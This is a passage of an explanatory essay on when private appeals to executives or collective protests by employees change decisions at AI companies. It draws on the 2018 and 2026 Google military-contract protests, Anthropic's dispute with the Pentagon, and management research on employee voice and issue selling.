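# Private appeals to executives and collective protest inside AI companies: when each one works

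## The two routes, and what counts as success

Employees of companies that build advanced AI have often tried to change what their employers make and whom they sell it to. Some appeal privately to the executives who make the decision, while others protest openly together through letters, petitions, walkouts and resignations. The best-known pair of cases comes from Google. In 2018 its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In the spring of 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use Gemini, its family of AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against that deal, and the count later reached about a thousand (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Management kept the deal and told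 staff that Google "proudly" works with the military.

### Private appeal, collective protest and what lies between

In a private appeal, one or a few employees try to change a decision by speaking or writing to the people who make it, without an audience. People in the industry also call this a backchannel. In 2026, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory), argued against the Pentagon deal over lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and then sent a direct message to the chief executive. Turner made this public in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* after resigning.

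Collective protest is joint action that the participants intend others to see, such as an open letter, a petition, a walkout, a sit-in or an announced mass resignation. Internal group pressure falls between private appeals and collective protest, with many employees pressing the same point inside the company, in chat threads or staff meetings, without addressing the public. An action can move from one category to another. In February 2026, more than 100 Google workers wrote to Dean asking for limits on military use of Gemini. Within a day the letter was in the press, including Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), whether or not every signer wanted publicity.

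Most later writing on the subject starts from a scheme that the economist Albert Hirschman published in 1970. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to repair it by complaining and proposing improvements, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes members slow to leave and gives them a reason to speak up. Private appeals and protests are both voice, and resignation is exit. Exit gets management's attention, but managers can't tell from a resignation alone what went wrong.

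The possibility that someone might leave gives weight to what that person says, but once they leave, the organisation has one critic fewer. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1994), a set of excerpts from the book, describes voice as "fatally weakened" when the most valuable members leave. Hirschman thought that the hippies came closer to voice than the pioneers who had simply moved west, because they made their withdrawal from American society so spectacular. A resignation in the press works in a similar way. When the research engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind over its military contracts, she gave up her say inside the company and gained one outside it (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

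Hirschman at first assumed that voice takes a lot of effort and exit almost none. He partly retracted this in a later essay that shares the title of his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. The American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, had reminded him that taking part is sometimes a reward in itself. This helps explain how a petition can gather a thousand names with little hope of success. It also means that an executive who receives one can't assume that everyone who signed is ready to quit.

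Hirschman took from the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell a distinction between vertical voice, which members address to those in charge, and horizontal voice, which they address to one another. In internal group pressure, horizontal voice has to come first, since people can hardly organise if they cannot talk to one another. Managers also overhear it and may respond before anyone drafts a demand. Google seems to have understood the importance of horizontal voice. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said in the same article that in 2026 some staff did not know about the letter against the Pentagon deal.

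### Who decides

It is not always obvious whom to appeal to at an AI company. The chief executive makes most large decisions, but the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Founders may hold control without running the company, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin do through their majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. The head of a laboratory inside a larger company, like DeepMind, may agree with the staff but lack the final say. An executive's support does not always change the decision. By Turner's account, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, the rival company that had refused the Pentagon's terms, and Google accepted those terms anyway.

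AI researchers have more leverage over their employers than most employees do. Few people know how to train the most capable models, and competing companies would hire most of them at once. A researcher who leaves for a rival takes that skill along. This leverage is uneven, though, and has probably shrunk for everyone below the top. Laura Nolan pointed to layoffs and to companies' belief that AI may replace engineers. The DeepMind researcher made the same point about headcounts and described what remained as "the little leverage that exists".

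One customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also shaped the choices of nearly every large AI company in 2026. In the autumn of 2025 it told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to yield. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products,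 and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The California court ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a different statute, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court likely to agree.

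Eight companies accepted the War Department's terms. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude. Executives elsewhere whose staff asked for Anthropic's two limits could therefore see that Anthropic was losing this work because of them.

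### A scale of outcomes

The later sections sort results into six kinds, because asking only whether an appeal or protest worked is too coarse. Most of the examples below come from Nolan.

| Outcome | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Drops or ends the thing employees objected to | Google lets Project Maven lapse, 2018 |
| Changed terms | Goes ahead, but under limits that bind someone | OpenAI's 2026 promise to renegotiate parts of its Pentagon deal, if it kept the promise |
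| New procedure | Adopts a rule or a review for later decisions | Google's AI principles, which followed Maven |
| Statement only | Explains, apologises or restates its values | Google's 2026 memo on "responsible AI" and military work, which did not mention the new contract |
| No change | Carries on without a real answer | The framework that Turner proposed to Google, which by his account nobody evaluated |
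| Retaliation | Punishes the people who spoke | Google's dismissals after the sit-ins of 2024 |

The first five outcomes are listed roughly from most to least successful. Retaliation needs a separate entry for each case, because a company can make concessions and punish the people who asked for them in the same month.

Google's 2026 agreement says its technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Fortune that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI read the contract as obliging Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. On this scale, the wording therefore counts as a statement rather than changed terms, even though it is in a contract.

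A second test is whether the change lasted. After Maven, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It took the pledge off its public website in February 2025 and signed the classified deal a little over a year later. In 2019, the Maven protest had won a reversal and a rule against repeating the mistake, but by 2026 it was clear that these gains had lasted only several years. That is still a significant result, but a company can drop a rule with much less publicity than it took to win it. It is too early to apply this test to the promises made in 2026.

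### What outsiders can and cannot see

One problem in comparing the two routes is that private appeals can be easier to see when they fail than when they succeed. When an appeal succeeds, the executive changes course, sometimes before anyone outside knows there was a plan, and both people have reasons to keep quiet. The executive doesn't want to look pressured, and the employee wants to be heard again next time. When an appeal fails, the employee may resign and write about it, as Turner did. Protesters want to be seen, so outsiders learn of their defeats as readily as their victories.

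Some invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Suppose 60 of 200 private appeals succeed and 4 of 20 protests do, so appeals work 30 per cent of the time and protests 20 per cent. Suppose also that outsiders hear of every protest, but of only one successful appeal and 14 of the 140 failed ones. Although everything they have heard is correct, they will calculate that about 7 per cent of appeals succeed (1 in 15) and conclude that protest works about three times as often.

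An opposite bias makes protest look less effective. Employees often protest only after private talks have failed, so protests tend to happen in cases where management is already committed to its position. A low success rate for protest may reflect hard cases more than a weak method.

Private dealings occasionally come to light by accident. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, exchanged emails and draft contract language, which the government had to hand over once Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that immediately after blacklisting the company, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with it and saying "we are very close here". The public insults gave no sign of this. This was a negotiation between a company and a customer, but an employee's talk with a chief executive is at least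 as well hidden, and lawsuits rarely expose it.

The other problem is working out what the company would have done anyway. Google had reasons to sign in 2026 that had nothing to do with its staff. Its competitors had accepted the same language, and Anthropic's situation at the time showed that refusing carried legal and business risks. The letter's failure is evidence about protest against that kind of outside pressure, but rather weak evidence about protest in general. Anthropic, by contrast, did what many employees at other companies were asking for, but Amodei had argued for such limits in public before the ultimatum, and the company told the court that giving them up would contradict its reason for existing. Crediting staff pressure would require a sign that its leaders had wavered. After OpenAI's Pentagon deal, employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee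 resigned, and then Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal. Outsiders can't tell how much the staff contributed to the apology.

Some evidence is still much better than the rest. The best is a dated document, such as a contract, an email, or a draft that shows what the company planned before anyone objected. Such documents are hard to get, and The Intercept had to sue for records used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Testimony is more believable when it runs against the witness's interest. An executive who says that staff forced him to act is more believable than an organiser who says so, and Turner's report that his own appeal failed is more believable than a claim of success would have been. An account that both sides agree on is better still.

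The Pentagon deals also allow a comparison that comes close to a natural experiment, since one customer made much the same demand of several companies within months. Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance and that Google's gave none. OpenAI had also faced the louder backlash, so the difference is consistent with pressure improving terms. But OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undo the guarantee.

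## Why managers accept in private what they resist in public

Contracts and leaked emails can show what a company decided, but seldom why an executive accepted one objection and resisted another. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from management research on employees in ordinary workplaces who suggest changes to their bosses. For decades, researchers mostly studied what makes people speak up. Research on how managers and colleagues respond is much newer, and *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) reviews it critically.

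Researchers often measure endorsement, a manager's support for a suggestion. Cheung and Liu, in *How Should We Speak*, asked people playing the part of a manager to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with statements such as "I think this person's comments should be implemented". Nieberle and Fladerer object that researchers have used the word for quite different responses. A manager who calls an idea worthwhile, one who passes it up the hierarchy and one who acts on it may all count as endorsing it. An employee who wants a contract changed needs a manager who acts, but most of the findings below concern opinions and intentions.

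### Face and what threatens it

The usual explanation for why an audience matters goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman. His 1955 essay "On Face-Work" defines face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter. People claim it by playing a part, such as the doctor who knows medicine or the host who is glad to see the guests. The part holds up only while the others present go along with it, so people protect one another's face as well as their own. They overlook slips, change the subject, or send a go-between to settle something delicate.

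A manager plays the role of a competent person in charge. Suppose an employee says the new release schedule won't work. The remark implies a fault in something the manager drew up or at least approved. If the two are alone, nobody else hears it. The manager can ask naive questions, admit to earlier doubts, and come back next week with a different schedule without explaining the change.

When an employee points out a problem with a schedule in a meeting, the manager hears it in front of a dozen other people, and agreeing on the spot looks like admitting a mistake. The manager now faces an image threat, the sense that a suggestion makes him or her look incompetent or weak in front of others. People under that kind of threat get defensive and think about protecting their image instead of whether the schedule works. The manager defends the schedule or questions whether the employee has the full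 picture, and is less likely to endorse the suggestion than if the employee had made the same one in private.

There is a reasonable argument that managers are more likely to accept suggestions made in public, because an audience holds them to account. A suggestion that ten people heard is harder to forget than one made over coffee. A manager who ignores it looks closed-minded, and the ten people may ask about it again. Rotterdam School of Management (2021) describes both views and says that researchers had until recently left the debate unsettled.

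### Public and private suggestions compared

In *Keeping It Between Us*, accepted by the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 2021, Sofya Isaakyan, Elad Sherf, Subra Tangirala and Hannes Guenter found that managers were less likely to endorse a suggestion that an employee made in public than one made in private, and that concern for their own image explained the difference. Tangirala said in *Have Something To Say?*, a 2021 summary by the University of Maryland's business school, that when someone speaks up publicly, managers feel they are losing control of the discussion and fear looking "inept in front of everyone".

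According to Tangirala, managers want to hear from their staff but prefer to do so one to one. A hostile reaction in a staff meeting is therefore weak evidence that the manager has rejected the point, since the same manager might have listened to it in private.

The penalty for speaking publicly was heaviest for employees who were not close to the manager. When a trusted colleague spoke up in front of others, the manager tended to give that person the benefit of the doubt and take the remark as an attempt to help. This difference supports the explanation that managers react to what they think a remark means about them. If they disliked public suggestions merely because meetings are a bad place to think, closeness to the manager would not matter.

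Managers' preference for hearing disagreement in private also disadvantages employees who aren't close to them. Rotterdam School of Management points out that people outside a manager's circle are the most likely to hold views the manager hasn't heard, and that they have the fewest chances to talk privately. A public meeting is often their only channel, and it is where the manager is least willing to listen. Alex Turner could put an argument to Google's chief scientist over lunch, but most of the thousand or so people who eventually signed the letter against the same contract presumably could not.

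Closeness may help less when the message is an objection. University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* describes research on prohibitive voice, which means raising a concern about a risk or objecting to how things are done. Hurst, one of the researchers, had expected that employees with strong relationships to their leaders would raise more of these concerns and that the leaders would be more receptive to them, but said "Neither was true." This is compatible with the findings of Isaakyan and colleagues, who asked how much a good relationship reduces the penalty for speaking up in front of others, not whether it makes unwelcome news more welcome. But staff who oppose a military contract are raising a concern, so Hurst's result is a reason not to expect too much from a close relationship with the chief executive.

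### Why habitual public speakers may still change more

Isaakyan's earlier doctoral research, finished in 2018, reached the same conclusion about managers' reactions. It also found, in what seems to be a contradiction, that employees who generally spoke up in public had more capacity to change their work group or organisation in the long run than those who generally spoke in private. *Employees' misplaced loyalty*, a conference paper from the same year by Isaakyan, Guenter and Sherf, describes this contrast in its subtitle as "perceived costs and actual benefits of public voice".

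The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Endorsement is one manager's reaction to one suggestion, while a person's capacity to bring change builds up over many occasions and depends on other people besides the manager. Someone who argues a point in a meeting and loses has still told a dozen colleagues about the problem. Some of them may agree, fix the part they control, or raise it again later, when the manager has had time to come round without seeming to give in. The accountability effect may also work more slowly than the embarrassment, which is sharpest in the meeting itself. Colleagues remember for months what the manager promised to look into.

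Speaking up may also change the speaker. Rotterdam School of Management reports that the more employees speak up, the more they come to see themselves as effective leaders, and that people who see themselves this way look for chances to lead. If so, someone who speaks up in public could lose most arguments and still become the person the team consults. But the causation might well run the other way. People who are already confident and well regarded are probably more willing to speak in front of others, and they would get more done through either channel.

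In the same doctoral research, employees who had a close, trusting relationship with their manager tended to raise concerns privately, whether or not the manager seemed open to public discussion. Presumably they want to spare the manager embarrassment, which is the kind of tact Goffman described. Yet these are the employees a manager would most readily forgive for speaking in public. As a result, the public objections a manager hears come disproportionately from people the manager already finds easy to discount.

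This suggests that a protest at an AI company could fail to win its demand and still change what colleagues think it is normal to question. That benefit mostly goes to people who stay, but three of the best-known critics of Google's military work, Laura Nolan, Turner and Sofia Liguori, left.

### Who gets a hearing, and in what tone

Whether a manager listens depends on more than the setting. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compares two kinds of message. Challenging voice aims to alter or destabilise accepted practices, policies or strategic directions, and the employee addresses it to the people who devised them or are responsible for maintaining them. Supportive voice aims to preserve what exists, for instance by defending a policy against criticism. Burris ran one field study and two experiments. The field study drew on 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors,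 according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*.

Burris found that managers rated employees who challenged them as worse performers than those who supported them, and endorsed the challengers' ideas less. He attributed this to managers seeing the challengers as less loyal and more threatening. The person who devised a policy is usually the only one who can reverse it, and would also lose the most face by doing so.

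Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel found in *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014) that managers who doubted their own ability to do the job asked for less input, and that their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, they found that managers avoided input out of ego defensiveness, the wish to protect a shaky sense of competence. Raising criticism in private removes the audience, but it doesn't fully solve this problem, because a manager who doubts his or her own ability will still hear the criticism.

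Theories disagree about how bluntly employees should speak to managers. An abstract in CUHK Business School's *Say what you need to say* sets out the two predictions. Managers may feel threatened when a subordinate challenges them directly, which favors hints and questions, but they also understand a direct message better and think about it for longer. Lam, Lee and Sui tested these predictions in one experiment and two field studies in *Say it as it is* (2019), and found that directness helps under certain conditions. In their two American studies, managers more often endorsed explicit suggestions when the speaker was credible. In their Chinese field study, directness worked for people who were polite. An expert who says plainly what should change gives the manager a reason to agree other than weakness, and politeness makes the same words less threatening.

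Hinting can hurt an employee in ways the employee may not notice. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* compared how much 7,578 employees of a national restaurant chain said they spoke up with how much their 335 general managers thought they did. When both agreed that an employee spoke up a lot, the employee did well on performance ratings and dismissals. Employees who thought they spoke up more than their managers had noticed did worse. One plausible reason, though the survey can't confirm it, is that some of them hinted so carefully that their managers missed the point.

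*Encouraging Voice Over Time*, Rosen's summary of the research for workplace psychologists, reports that managers respond better to people with expertise and status. However, high-status employees tend to be careless about tone and can lose that advantage, while lower-status employees who stay polite often do well. It helps to speak colloquially and explain how an idea would work when the two people are close, and to speak politely and explain why it is worth doing when they are more distant. Managers endorse complicated ideas less, particularly those that need resources and the cooperation of other departments. Raising a problem together with a solution makes the speaker more likeable, and a colleague's public support can make an idea seem better.

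There is little research on whether speaking for a group helps, though that last point seems to suggest it would. Cheung and Liu knew of no earlier direct test. They randomly assigned 99 undergraduates to different versions of two stories and asked them to imagine being in charge. In one story, the reader manages a local transport company about to introduce new bus routes, and an employee speaks up at a meeting a few days beforehand. In the other, the reader heads a committee that has to enforce a no-bag rule at a student dance marathon. The speaker voices either an individual view or a group's, and either proposes an improvement or raises a concern.

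If anything, readers endorsed the group's view slightly less than the individual's, though Cheung and Liu had expected the opposite. In the bus story, average endorsement was 5.62 out of 7 for the individual and 5.43 for the group, a gap that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the marathon story the averages were 5.08 and 4.86, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether an individual or a group spoke made almost no difference to how much readers liked the speaker or how they rated the speaker's performance. Readers endorsed proposals slightly more than concerns, with averages of 5.65 and 5.42 in the bus story.

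This is weak evidence. With about 50 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary), and the gap in the bus story is about a quarter of one. The write-up also has slips. Cheung and Liu print identical averages for endorsement and for performance ratings when they compare proposals with concerns in the marathon story, and they call their prediction about groups "partially supported" when the result went against it.

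The design usefully keeps the audience the same while varying the number of people behind the suggestion, because the speaker addresses a meeting in every version. Protest usually changes both at once, which makes it hard to tell whether an executive is resisting the number of signatures or the number of onlookers. This limited evidence suggests that signatures alone do little to offend or impress managers.

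### From line managers to chief executives

Nearly all of this research concerns line managers and suggestions for doing the work better. Nieberle and Fladerer define voice as constructive remarks about work practices addressed to someone inside the organisation, which excludes an open letter in the press against a weapons contract. *When Employees Speak Up, Companies Win*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article based on a survey of 6,000 employees, warns that headlines about activist staff give an inaccurate picture of how people generally raise issues at work. For the same reason, research on ordinary workplace suggestions may be a poor guide to activist staff.

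Image threat should also apply to chief executives. Employees who protest a deal their chief executive has announced fit Burris's definition of challenging voice almost perfectly, because they are trying to undo a strategic direction in front of the person who chose it. The audience is also far larger than a bus company manager's, and the press keeps a record of what everyone said, so a public reversal would be more humiliating for the chief executive.

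A line manager in a meeting worries mainly about the team, but a chief executive has several audiences, and they may disagree about what looks weak. When Google's staff wrote against the classified deal in 2026, the Pentagon was also watching, and it had just blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on limits. Giving in would have pleased the signatories and might have alarmed the Pentagon. An executive in that position could resist in public for reasons that have little to do with pride, and would probably resist in private as well.

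An audience can even make an executive more likely to concede. Goffman described a standard way of repairing damaged face: somebody points out the offence, the offender offers something such as an apology, and the others accept it. Sam Altman's apology over OpenAI's Pentagon deal looks like such an offering. Employees and customers had already made up their minds by then, so denying the fault would not have hidden it. The workplace studies mostly cover an earlier stage, when a manager can still hope to persuade people that nothing is wrong. If this is right, public criticism makes executives more resistant at first but may make them more willing to concede once most people share it.

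The experiments also leave out most of what gives protest its force. Cheung and Liu's bus manager loses nothing by saying no, because nobody in the story can resign, talk to a reporter or stop work on the routes. Endorsement measures whether the manager is persuaded, but a chief executive can give way while unpersuaded and resentful because carrying on would do too much damage. So the finding that managers dislike public suggestions helps show what protest has to overcome, but it is very weak evidence of how often protest succeeds.

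Privacy is harder to get at a large AI company than in a restaurant, as the Google workers who wrote to Jeff Dean in February 2026 soon found. An executive who expects a message to leak has reason to react as if it were already public, and the employee then faces the drawbacks of speaking publicly without having chosen to. The advantage that Isaakyan and colleagues found is probably limited to conversations between two people who trust each other not to repeat them.

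Finally, a sympathetic listener may not be able to do anything. Burris, McClean and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Agency to Implement Voice* that the outcome of a suggestion depends on the position and competence of the person who hears it. They studied sales staff at an American insurance company, then followed specific suggestions from employees in a range of industries. Competent managers got ideas implemented through the resources they controlled, while competent peers did so through their own ability to act.

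Burris and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) which shows how much managers' opinions can differ from results. Speaking up had a correlation of 0.59 with managers' ratings of an employee's performance but only 0.09 with objective measures, although very few studies had such measures. Turner's appeal to Dean fits this pattern, since Dean was senior and apparently sympathetic but the contract still went ahead.

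The same article cites an earlier study by James Detert and colleagues, in which business units performed better when employees took suggestions to their leaders and worse when they took them to coworkers who lacked the power to act on them. In most workplaces, that is a good reason not to grumble to colleagues. Horizontal voice, O'Donnell's term for members' talk with one another, can be more useful in an AI laboratory, because a few hundred researchers whom the laboratory would struggle to replace can do a good deal about a problem if they find out how many of them agree.

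## How employees get an issue onto the executive agenda

The studies of image threat examine managers who are already listening. In a company with thousands of employees, getting an executive's attention can be harder than persuading them. Chief executives are busy with customers, lawsuits, budgets and competitors' launches, so an objection they might well accept can sit unread in a shared document until long after the decision is made.

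Management scholars use the term issue selling for the work of getting senior managers to notice an issue and act on it by choosing its framing, channel, timing and allies. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford laid out the idea in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993). They argue that no issue is important in itself. A worrying test result, for example, matters to executives only if somebody persuades them that it affects the company's performance, and they can attend to only a few such claims at a time.

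An employee therefore has several choices to make before raising an issue. Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks the company guards its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) badly. The engineer has to decide whether to raise the whole problem or only the part that somebody could fix this quarter, and whether to present it as a risk of theft, an obstacle to winning bank customers, or a broken promise. Going alone is quick, while involving the head of security gives the appeal more authority but also gives the head of security a chance to weaken it. The engineer also has to choose between a formal review, a one-to-one meeting and a conversation with the chief executive's assistant, and decide whether to act now or wait for the next budget round.

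Employees also judge whether to raise an issue at all. In *Reading the Wind* (1997), Dutton, Ashford and colleagues asked middle managers what makes it a good or bad time to raise something with top management. For a good time, they most often named top managers' willingness to listen and a supportive culture. For a bad time, they named fear of the consequences. An executive with a reputation for not listening will therefore hear of fewer problems, and may mistake the quiet for agreement. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of people who make software, gives a rough idea of how often employees stay quiet. Of 123 respondents who had come across ethical issues in their own software, 75 felt that their opinions on such issues were valued. About one in five rarely or never shared their views with more senior colleagues.

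### What hospital managers said had worked

The best-known evidence on how people sell issues comes from a single nonprofit hospital. For *Moves that Matter* (2001), Dutton, Ashford, Regina O'Neill and Katherine Lawrence asked 42 middle managers there about times they had tried to draw top managers' attention to something, such as an outdated practice, a budget that needed to grow or a danger to staff and patients. They collected 82 accounts, covering both successes and failures.

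MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* sorts managers' "moves", meaning anything they did to win attention for an issue, into three groups. Packaging meant presenting the issue with the logic of a business plan and connecting it to other issues or goals. Involvement meant bringing in peers and superiors, formally or informally. Process meant using formal channels, learning about the issue before trying to sell it, and getting the timing right, including when to persist and when to call in other people. Packaging, involvement and timing stood out in the managers' explanations of what made the difference.

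Those explanations also depended heavily on local knowledge. Managers needed to know who had influence, who would feel the effects of a change, what a proper proposal looked like in that hospital, and what top management was trying to achieve. Someone with the same facts and a better presentation, but without that knowledge, would presumably have done worse. This is a problem for a junior researcher who joined an AI company six months ago and has never seen executives make a decision.

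The hospital evidence offers limited guidance on whether to appeal privately or publicly. The managers favoured formal channels, but these can be private, as with a memo to a vice-president, while a sarcastic question at a staff meeting is informal and public. A formal proposal may work well because it leaves a record and calls for a reply without embarrassing anybody. The managers were clearer that involving others mattered, but their allies were peers and bosses, often people whose help the change would need. This is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a petition signed by hundreds of strangers.

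The accounts also rely on memory, and people who got their way tend to remember having had a plan. Dutton and her colleagues recorded what experienced managers at one hospital believed about selling issues, which may differ from what persuaded their superiors. Many of the issues involved goals any hospital already has, such as patient safety.

Ashford and James Detert, another management professor, later turned this research into advice. University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss* summarises it, advising employees to fit the pitch to the audience's goals, show how the idea serves the organisation's larger aims, keep passion from turning into anger, wait for the right moment, find allies, use the kind of data that leaders prefer, and bring a solution along with the problem. Ashford and Detert also advise presenting an idea as an opportunity rather than a response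 to a threat. That advice does not fit well with what people who work on AI ethics report, as described below.

Employees can get better at issue selling with practice. Jennifer Howard-Grenville's *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* (2007) follows a group at a high-tech manufacturer over six years as its members tried to bring environmental concerns into the design of new manufacturing processes. They adjusted their moves based on earlier attempts and gradually built up assets that made the next attempt easier. An employee who objects to a product launch three weeks away does not have time to learn and build up assets in this way.

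### Whether to argue from money or from morals

When employees want management to address a social problem, they tend to argue that doing so would be profitable. In a set of slides, Mayer (2016) cites research by Scott Sonenshein showing that employees seldom talk about morality when they try to influence management. Executives answer for profits, and a moral argument can make the speaker sound naive or accusing.

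*The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) tested whether employees are right to think so, using three workplace surveys and one experiment in which participants responded to a written scenario. According to the Center for Positive Organizations' *Fostering social change at work takes more than money*, the issues included protecting the environment, expanding health care and curbing poverty, and success meant getting the manager to devote something, such as time, to the issue. Mayer's slides say the basic approach was to ask employees which arguments they had used and managers how effective the appeal had been. This avoids one weakness of the hospital study, in which the same person described the attempt and explained the result.

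Moral language was more influential than the business case, especially when the employee framed it to fit the organisation's values or mission. In Mayer's slides, which cover an earlier version of the project with five studies, the business case had no effect, the moral case sometimes helped, and the moral case that fitted the company's mission persuaded best. For example, a bank employee might say that a new overdraft fee is unfair to poor customers. On this evidence, it would be more persuasive to say that the bank was founded to serve people whom other banks turned away, and that the fee falls hardest on them.

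Mayer and colleagues also tested two explanations for why this works. The argument might inspire the manager to help other people, or it might create a sense of obligation, which they measured as the guilt a manager expects to feel after doing nothing. The results supported obligation, which helps explain why fit matters. A manager can dismiss someone else's moral standard as opinion, but it is harder to dismiss one that the company has published on its website and the manager has probably repeated to new recruits. Rice Business reports that Sonenshein, one of the researchers, advises employees to listen closely to how the company describes its values, internally and publicly, and to refer to those values when they raise an issue.

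The effects look modest, since the effectiveness axis on a chart in Mayer's slides runs only from 5 to 6. A survey also makes it hard to rule out that employees save moral language for managers they already know are sympathetic. The experiment avoids that problem, but its participants were responding to written scenarios and did not have to fund anything. The employees in these studies also mostly wanted a manager to do something good that the company was not yet doing. Asking a chief executive to give up a contract is a larger request, and guilt would have to outweigh much more.

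### What works for people who sell responsible AI

Some employees of technology companies work on responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. A large part of their job is persuading management to take up these issues. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they usually have no authority, formal review or budget to rely on and must persuade one colleague at a time.

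For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023 about what had led their companies to give responsible AI work more priority. The interviewees did this work or had a say over it. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked on products and four were managers or executives. Their industries included health care, banking and entertainment.

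All sixteen mentioned the fear of bad press. Six said it helped to keep a list of other companies' public failures, and one said that "the most effective thing was pointing to failures of other companies". Nearly all mentioned the law. One pointed out that even a weak lawsuit can frighten a company, because the court may force it to hand over internal documents. Fear could also backfire, as it did at one company where managers were so afraid of criticism that they avoided doing anything visible about responsible AI.

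This clashes with the advice to present an idea as an opportunity, and it seems to clash with the finding that the business case has no effect. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues asked advocates what had worked, and Mayer's project suggests that advocates overrate business arguments. But the issues also differ. A company will rarely be sued for ignoring poverty in its city, but it may well be sued if its hiring software rejects women. When the harm comes from the company's own product, a warning about the consequences is more than a moral argument put in business terms, and a manager has better reason to believe it.

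The interviews also offer some support for moral appeals. One participant found that appealing to people's morals often worked. The same person described waiting for the chief executive to send round a letter about rigour and quality, then presenting responsible AI as an example of both. Another found it easier to raise certain concerns after the company rewrote its official values to include attention to users. Three participants said the best pitch combined a number with a story about a user's experience. The number was usually harder to provide, and seven participants wanted better ways to measure the harms they were describing.

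The audience matters as much as the argument. Many of the AI agent builders interviewed for *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) approached ethical questions through legal standards, company policy or business practice. A manager who thinks that way may not recognise a moral argument as a reason for the company to act. One of Wang's participants similarly said that colleagues who care deeply about AI safety might come to care about fairness because of its long-term benefit to people, but not because of compliance.

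*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in the industry, published up to August 2025. It identifies four arguments for responsible AI work that practitioners saw as likely to win support from their teams or leaders. These were that the work could be made less of a burden, that it could protect long-term profit and reputation, that customers wanted it, and that present or future laws could require it. Customer demand was most persuasive when it was concrete. In two of the studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained ground once specific customers asked for it. Legal arguments did best in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments.

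Long-term profit was one of the arguments practitioners used most, but Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in many studies said it was more likely to produce surface-level compliance than real change. A company that adopts a fairness tool for its reputation has what it wanted as soon as it can announce the tool. On this report's scale of outcomes, that is a statement, or at best a new procedure.

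Both works rely mostly on practitioners' accounts of their own experience. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Wang and colleagues looked for past successes, so they have no comparable failures to show whether the same arguments also failed. Still, the review mainly criticizes companies for neglecting this work, even though five of its nine authors are at Microsoft Research and Microsoft has an interest in the opposite conclusion.

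### One objection, written three ways

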